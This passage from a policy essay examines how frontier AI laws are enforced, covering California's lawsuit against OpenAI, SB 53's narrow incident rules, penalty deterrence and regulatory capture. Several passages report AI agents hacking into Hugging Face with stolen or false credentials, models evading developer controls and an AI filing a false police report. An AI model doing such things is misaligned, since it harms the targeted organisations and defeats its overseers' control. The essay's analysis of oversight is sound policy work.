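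OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. It said that since July it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point has some support. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. But a common practice can still be unsafe, and OpenAI's competitors did not make the public statements that California calls deceptive.

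### Why the state relied on older laws

The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance section of its Civil Code, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice, so the state can use it without a rule written for AI. A public nuisance is an interference with rights the whole community shares, and a court can order whoever causes it to stop.

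California's claims against OpenAI overlap, according to a summary on the forum LessWrong (Vinyas, 2026, *Vinyas's Shortform*). The state argues that OpenAI acted unlawfully by creating a public nuisance and unfairly by developing highly capable models without matching safeguards. It also argues that OpenAI acted deceptively, citing the company's statements about safety and its agents' use of stolen or false credentials. The state could therefore win on one theory even if it loses on another.

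SB 53 would have been much harder to use. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the internal model crossed that threshold. Even if it did, OpenAI would have to report only four kinds of critical safety incident, and LawAI explains why the break-in probably was not one of them.

| Incident under SB 53 | When the developer must report it | Does the July break-in fit? |
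|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | If it causes death or bodily injury | No |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | If more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or damage exceeds $1 billion | No |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls | If this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

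A report would also have given the state little information. The developer need only briefly describe what happened and when, explain why it counts as a reportable incident, and state whether the model was in internal use. Developers must separately send summaries of their risk assessments for internal models, but these summaries cover only what the company has assessed.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, whether or not anyone is hurt. Bonta's accusation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies sounds similar, but a watchdog group made a more direct argument in February 2026, when it alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that some wording in its framework was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The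 exchange exposes a weakness in the law, because the company that must follow the framework also writes it, whereas steamboat inspectors had a pressure limit set by Congress.

No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, eleven months after it took effect. Only the attorney general can seek its penalties, according to Regulatory Oversight (2025), although whistleblowers can sue to protect themselves. The state has pursued the most serious known incident, so this record does not amount to selective non-enforcement. The lack of SB 53 cases seems to reflect the law's narrow terms more than reluctance to act.

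OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called the narrower approach a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under a later executive order, state officials must recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents. LawAI proposes that developers report events anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. It also proposes giving the state's emergency services office power to investigate.

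Older laws have their own drawbacks. Judges must decide case by case what counts as unfair, so a victory would not give other companies a clear standard. Lawsuits can also take a long time. California counties and cities sued lead paint makers under public nuisance law in a case that began in 2000, and three companies agreed to pay $305 million in 2019. A judge could order interim changes at OpenAI much sooner, but the company would probably appeal.

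Four advocacy groups filed a wider case four days before Bonta filed his. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and cites incidents including a false report by an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police. The groups want court-ordered changes, not damages. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, so the case could fail before a judge considers the companies' conduct.

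The other states' suits concern a different kind of harm. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that they concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more states followed in October. These cases also rest largely on general consumer law. As in the tobacco cases, a settlement with one attorney general does not bind the others.

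Federal prosecutors might also have a case under the main American law against computer hacking. LawAI considers the argument plausible, but courts would first have to decide how a company can intend something that its AI agents did unprompted.

### What the penalties are worth

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion at that level. The actual ceiling would be lower for now, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500.

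Suppose a developer of this size gains $100 million by skipping a safety measure and releasing a model earlier. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the probability of being penalized is higher than the gain divided by the penalty. For the EU's maximum fine, this threshold is $100 million ÷ $1.5 billion, or 6.7%. The table repeats the calculation for a gain of $1 billion, which is about one week's revenue for OpenAI.

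| Sanction | Penalty | Probability needed to offset a $100 million gain | Probability needed to offset a $1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, maximum fine | $1.5 billion | 6.7% | 67% |
| EU, a quarter of the maximum | $375 million | 27% | Not even certainty is enough |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Not even certainty is enough | Not even certainty is enough |
| SB 53, 100 violations | $100 million | 100% | Not even certainty is enough |
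| Unfair competition, 700 violations | $1.75 million | Not even certainty is enough | Not even certainty is enough |
| Unfair competition, 1 million violations | $2.5 billion | 4% | 40% |

The table includes a row for a quarter of the maximum because regulators seldom impose the largest fine available. Meta's €1.2 billion penalty in 2023, the largest under the EU's data protection law at the time, was a little over a quarter of what the law allowed.

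The Unfair Competition Law has the smallest penalty per violation, but it could produce the largest total, depending on how a court counts violations. If a judge counted one violation for each agent in the July attack, OpenAI would owe at most $1.75 million. If the judge instead counted one for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading statement about safety, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A California appeals court accepted a large count in 2022, when it upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations of this law and a related one on false advertising. Violations would be harder to count for OpenAI's statements about its internal tests, because those statements reached a less definite audience than a sales brochure does.

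SB 53's penalty is too small to deter a large developer unless the state can prove a great many violations. A single penalty would take back 1% of the smaller gain. A penalty could still embarrass a company, and a proven violation might help people who later sue over the same conduct, but these effects are hard to quantify.

Orders to stop can cost a company more than fines. If a fifth of a company's $50 billion in annual revenue came from the EU, a three-month ban on sales there would cost it $2.5 billion, well above the maximum fine. Bonta has asked that OpenAI give up its profits, which would remove the gain from a violation. A company has little reason to break the rules if it expects to be caught and to lose whatever it made by doing so. But a court would first have to work out how much of OpenAI's profit came from unsafe testing, and an unreleased model has no sales to measure.

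### Voluntary commitments and outside assessors

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and AI companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

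Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before anyone has settled what they should check. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, the arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat. Missing the deadline breaks no law, but a company that announces an audit and then neglects it could face a claim like California's, which relies partly on what OpenAI told people about its safeguards.

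Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires by letting outsiders work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

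Some redaction is necessary, since a report describing an unfixed security flaw would help attackers. But readers cannot tell whether a passage was blacked out to protect a secret or to hide an embarrassing finding. Letting a regulator see the full text would be one remedy. Delay also matters, because a warning published after a model's release cannot affect the decision to release it. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to keep its access has a reason to agree.

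Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison describes their access better than their authority. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and they report to an agency that can punish it. Embedded assessors can only publish what they find, and the company can decline to renew the arrangement. Their findings can still help people with legal powers. METR's investigation in August established how many agents joined the July attack, and LawAI uses the same figures to argue that the breach was serious enough that OpenAI had to report it.

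## Do frontier AI rules face the same pressures? The argument premise by premise

Officials had announced no fines under the new frontier AI laws by early December 2026, but the laws are so recent that this is weak evidence of how strictly they will be enforced. The case for expecting weak enforcement has four premises and rests mainly on what happened in older industries.

1. A few companies have a great deal at stake in the rules, while each member of the public has only a little.
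2. Regulators depend on those companies for information and skilled staff.
3. The companies can quickly make a government pay for being strict, by withholding models or investment or because the government itself uses their products.
4. Officials may lawfully decline to act, and competition with China gives them a reason to.

If all four premises are true, officials will tend to enforce frontier AI rules less strictly than lawmakers intended. A single fine or dropped case would not settle whether this tendency exists. Enforcement can weaken without regulatory capture, because a government that fears falling behind China may hold back even if no company asks it to.

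### Two studies of capture in AI policy

Two research teams have looked for capture in AI policy, and neither found proof that AI companies had already captured their regulators. Such proof would make much of the argument unnecessary.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. They showed the experts a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Experts in 15 interviews pointed to agenda-setting, where companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10 and control over information in 9.

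Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about the industry's influence. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes Carpenter and Moss's test hard to apply, because it starts from an agreed definition of the public interest.

The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through their own contacts. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The experts said little about enforcement because nobody was enforcing such rules yet. One did give a warning, citing social media, where Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race. Enforcers had not understood what was happening and had lacked the capacity to stop it, and the expert thought each year without enforcement made the lack of it seem more normal.

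*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts companies' and governments' conduct into 27 "mechanisms" of capture and finds 249 instances in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the EU's negotiations over the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the shared articles but only 3% of the Reuters stories, so the results depend heavily on which articles the team chose.

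Two people read each article separately. They initially agreed exactly on 21 of the 100 articles and not at all on 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The categories are also very broad, and include exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining of unfair treatment and breaking copyright law, none of which necessarily changes a regulator's decision. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs, though they also urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their list is useful for deciding what to investigate, but the argument about enforcement needs other evidence.

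### Large stakes, divided companies

OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The centre, which wants stricter limits on election spending, reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of that November's congressional elections.

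Lobbying costs much less. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same months, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These totals also cover lobbying on taxes, contracts and other matters. OpenAI, with revenue of $50 billion a year, takes in $7.5 million about every 80 minutes, while few individuals would give up a day's pay to lobby on the other side.

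Most of the election money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats.

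The networks fought each other directly in June, in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Counts limited to the two main networks total $21 million to $23 million. Micah Lasher beat Bores 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted (*Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

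Leading the Future defeated its target, Bores, but probably gained little. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. He was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, and neither AI network had spent heavily to elect him.

The money may still frighten other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks were partly trying to show legislators what happens to those who regulate AI with or without the industry's approval. Gordon and Hafer gave a similar account of political spending by the owners of nuclear plants. But Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), did not expect the result to scare future candidates away from AI safety.

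After the primaries the networks became more cautious. A week before the November vote, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest such sum was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

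Some headlines exaggerate the AI industry's role in the elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency and AI industries together spent $250 million and that most of their money in competitive races backed losers. But about $170 million of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups.

The spending also shows how far AI companies disagree. By late June, groups that wanted stronger rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and groups that wanted lighter ones had spent $22 million, although a campaigner for AI safety told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The Australian miners were much more united. But a company that supports a law has the same interest as its rivals in avoiding a penalty under it, so the AI industry may be less divided over enforcement than over legislation.

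### Whether public concern is enough

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives a reason to expect companies to lose more often as the public takes notice. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, where managers usually got what they wanted as long as voters ignored the subject. Politicians deferred to the managers' expertise, and the managers had good access to the committees that wrote the rules. Those advantages help much less once an issue becomes prominent, because politicians have to worry about voters.

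Americans are concerned about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and 64% said AI was developing too fast, compared with 8% who said too slowly. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win control of Congress.

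But people can worry about AI without ranking it among their top issues. Rogelberg describes a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39. The survey took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so AI may rank higher now. Voters who do care about AI have no obvious way to act on that concern, because few of them think either party handles it better (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

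Much of the anger is also about AI data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night. A politician can respond by opposing a data centre, but that doesn't affect whether OpenAI must report an escaped agent.

Enforcement usually gets less public attention than legislation. The RAISE Act made Bores nationally known, but few voters will hear how New York's financial regulator defines a safety incident, or whether the AI Office accepts a company's excuse for a late report. By Culpepper's reasoning, companies should do better in these decisions than they did in the elections. The premise about unequal stakes therefore holds best for routine enforcement and worst just after a disaster, when the public is watching.

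### Dependence on companies for information and staff

A company knows far more than any regulator about models it has not released, so the regulator may have to rely on the company for information. California, for example, has complained that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material.

However, companies do not seem to dominate the published evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. These results do not fit the pattern Wendy Wagner described, in which companies overwhelm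 agencies with technical material.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the idea of information capture. But they counted sources, which does not measure influence. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. And a public comment includes the results of a company's private safety tests only if the company chooses to disclose them. Regulators can get published research from universities, but only the developer can tell them how an unreleased model has been behaving.

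Pressure through staffing is harder to assess. Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of people moving between government and industry in the 100 articles they analysed, six of them in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the American government's AI testing institute under President Biden, joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves are not evidence that officials went easy on anyone, and the study of securities lawyers found that those who later left for private firms had been, if anything, tougher while in government. Recruitment is probably the bigger problem, because AI companies can pay the few people able to test a frontier model much more than a government can.

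Outside assessors and whistleblowers reduce this dependence. METR's investigation of the July attack gave the public details that OpenAI might have preferred to keep private. Employees also have more protection than they used to. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it. SB 53 now forbids retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

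These protections have gaps. SB 53's main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may not be covered. Assessors get access only when a company invites them. A legal right of access would serve a regulator better, and the AI Office has that right but few staff to use it. Every regulator depends on the companies to some extent, but the federal government, which relies on voluntary agreements, has the least power to reduce that dependence.

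### Threats to withhold models

Several technology companies have kept AI products out of Europe or warned that they might.

| Case | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | OpenAI blocked Italian users after the data protection authority ordered it to stop using their data | Service returned in about four weeks, with an age check and more privacy information |
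| OpenAI and the AI Act, May 2023 | Altman said the company would try to comply with the draft law but would cease operating in the EU if it could not | Two days later he said it had no plans to leave |
| Google's chatbot Bard, 2023 | The EU launch came almost four months after the American one, while Ireland's regulator asked for more information | Google launched it in July with added privacy controls |
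| Meta's Llama models that interpret images, 2024 | Meta withheld them from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment | The licence for the next generation, in 2025, still excluded EU companies |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Apple delayed it on European iPhones, citing the Digital Markets Act | It arrived in spring 2025 |

None of these episodes forced a government to give up a rule within days, as the French and Brazilian blockades did, and in Italy the company gave way. Most of the episodes also concerned data protection or competition law rather than rules for frontier AI. A company may also delay a launch simply because it is doing the checks that the law requires beforehand.

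Europeans who could not get one company's product could usually use another's, which limited the pressure on their governments. The availability of alternatives also helped Austin hold out against Uber and Lyft. OpenAI seems to have achieved more by persuasion than by threatening to leave. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and the final Act did not do so.

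Substitutes may become less useful as governments and companies build more of their work around particular models. An office worker can switch chatbots in an afternoon, but a hospital that has tested its software with one model may need months to replace it. That would give the hospital good reason to lobby against a ban on that model.

### Investment and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

AI companies' investment gives them more structural power than their products do, at least in the United States, because no president wants to be blamed for ending the AI boom. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, though he added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have encouraged some growth elsewhere.

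The companies have less power over a particular state or town. In places that have just voted against data centres, a threat to build one elsewhere might even be popular. California has more to lose, because its budget depends heavily on taxes from people who work in technology. In September 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if officials blocked the company's restructuring. The company denied having plans to leave, and Altman later said he had told Attorney General Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Bonta allowed the restructuring, subject to conditions. The company's presence in California did not prevent him from suing over the Hugging Face attack a year later.

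A government that uses a company's models can become dependent on them, but it can also punish the company. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused these restrictions. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in defence work, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

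Anthropic challenged the government's supply chain risk designations in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

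The dispute shows that the American government can be very harsh with a frontier company, and that a rival will quickly take the business. It also shows that the government depended somewhat on the company, since Trump's order allowed up to six months to phase Claude out. But the government used its power to remove a company's own limits on how customers used its model. That is weak evidence that it would be as harsh in enforcing a safety rule, particularly against a supplier that had given the military what it asked for.

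So far, companies have had only a modest ability to quickly hurt governments in Europe and California. Their ability is greater in Washington, mainly because of investment and military use, and it could grow everywhere.

### Officials' discretion and competition with China

American officials can usually decline to enforce a rule without having to defend the decision in court. President Trump has given them a reason to do so by opposing any slowdown in AI development, which he says would give China an advantage. Birhane and colleagues found that appeals to the national interest, including warnings about losing an AI race, were the third most common justification for favouring the industry in the articles they studied.

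In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission barred Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews, from selling such a service. In December 2025 the commission cancelled the order, citing the Trump administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI. Rytr is not a frontier company, and the commission also said that the original complaint was legally weak. But the decision shows that an agency may reverse completed enforcement as well as decline to open new cases.

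Competition with China is a stronger argument against some rules than against others. A long compulsory delay before each release could shrink American companies' lead. A duty to report an escaped agent within 72 hours would hardly slow them at all, and rules against the theft of models would help keep them ahead. The administration has also let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China, which suggests that it does not put the race above everything else. Most voters do not either, since slightly fewer than half of those in the Associated Press poll considered competing with China highly important, compared with about eight in ten for human control of AI.

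Officials in Washington cannot stop everybody else from acting. California, nine other states and several advocacy groups have sued OpenAI, and the AI Office has opened inquiries. It is hard to make a deal with so many opponents at once, as the tobacco companies discovered.

This protection is weaker than the number of enforcers suggests, because each of the main frontier laws depends on a single one. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and only the European Commission can fine a company under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Congress could also preempt the state laws, and Washington can threaten the EU with tariffs. The premise that officials will decline to act is strong for the federal government, but California's attorney general has so far done the opposite. It is too early to tell in the EU.

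### The opposite worry: strict rules could serve the wrong interests

Some critics of AI regulation expect capture to produce too many rules rather than too few because, as Stigler argued, established companies can use regulation to keep competitors out. These critics could point to Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, when he said a new agency should license the most capable models. A company that already employs lawyers and safety researchers can get a licence more easily. A hypothetical outside audit costing $2 million a year would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

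Some duties also favour one way of doing business. A general duty to be able to shut models down would stop companies from releasing models for anybody to download, because they cannot recall the copies, while a company that runs its model on its own servers could comply by switching it off.

Wei and colleagues found little support for this worry among their experts. Most feared weak rules, and only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. One of the three pointed out that billion-dollar training runs already keep most competitors out. Another thought AI companies were not yet trying to use regulation this way because their products were not yet commercially successful, a reason that no longer applies. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some businesses are sincere when they accuse others of seeking capture. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, the investment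 firm whose founders later gave $50 million to Leading the Future.

The companies' behaviour since then mostly contradicts the theory. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although its main duties would have fallen on developers of very expensive models. Eight days after Altman asked the Senate to require licences, he warned that OpenAI might leave the EU. Anthropic does support stronger rules and might benefit if competitors had to match precautions it already takes, but it would have to follow them too. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act reduce the danger to small companies by reserving their main duties for large developers.

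Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in Trump's White House in 2025, raises a different objection, that interests outside the AI industry could capture a central AI regulator. Doctors, lawyers and accountants, for example, have well-organised professional bodies and would have a great deal to lose if software took over their work. A regulator with the power to approve every use of AI might end up protecting their fees in the name of safety. Carpenter and Moss's definition would count this as capture only if the regulated industry itself brought it about, but the public would be just as badly off if other professions did.

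Ball's concern is a strong argument against giving one agency control over everything AI does, but a much weaker one against narrow rules for frontier developers. An agency that collects incident reports from a dozen companies and checks their safety tests can do little to help an accountant who wants less competition.

### Where the argument holds

The four premises do not hold equally in each place.

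| Premise | US federal government | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have much more at stake than individual voters | Holds, though companies disagree about the rules | Holds, with the same division | Holds, and manufacturers lobby too |
| Regulators depend on companies | Strongly: access is voluntary | Partly: the state can subpoena, but required reports are brief | Partly: the AI Office can demand access, but has few testers |
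| Companies can impose quick costs | Partly: through investment and military use | Little sign so far | Little sign so far beyond delayed products |
| Officials decline to act | Strongly | Not in the most serious known case | Too early to tell |

The conclusion can hold even if not all four premises are true. In Washington, unequal stakes and officials willing to hold back from enforcing the rules would be enough to keep enforcement weak, even if no company threatened to withdraw a model. Better information would not help much there, because the government would still have to be willing to use it. States' freedom to enforce their own laws matters more, so a federal law that displaced those laws without creating a willing enforcer would do the most damage.

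California has the opposite problem. Its attorney general is willing to act, but SB 53 gives him little information and allows only small penalties. Wider reporting duties and larger fines would make more difference there than in Washington. The EU already has large fines and a legal right of access. Its weak points are the small number of people who can test a frontier model and the Commission's limited willingness to finish cases that might provoke the American government.

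Culpepper's account also suggests a way to test the argument. If public attention keeps officials active, they should open fewer cases and settle for less as memories of the Hugging Face attack fade. If they are just as strict in two or three years, without a new disaster, the comparison with older industries will have been too pessimistic.
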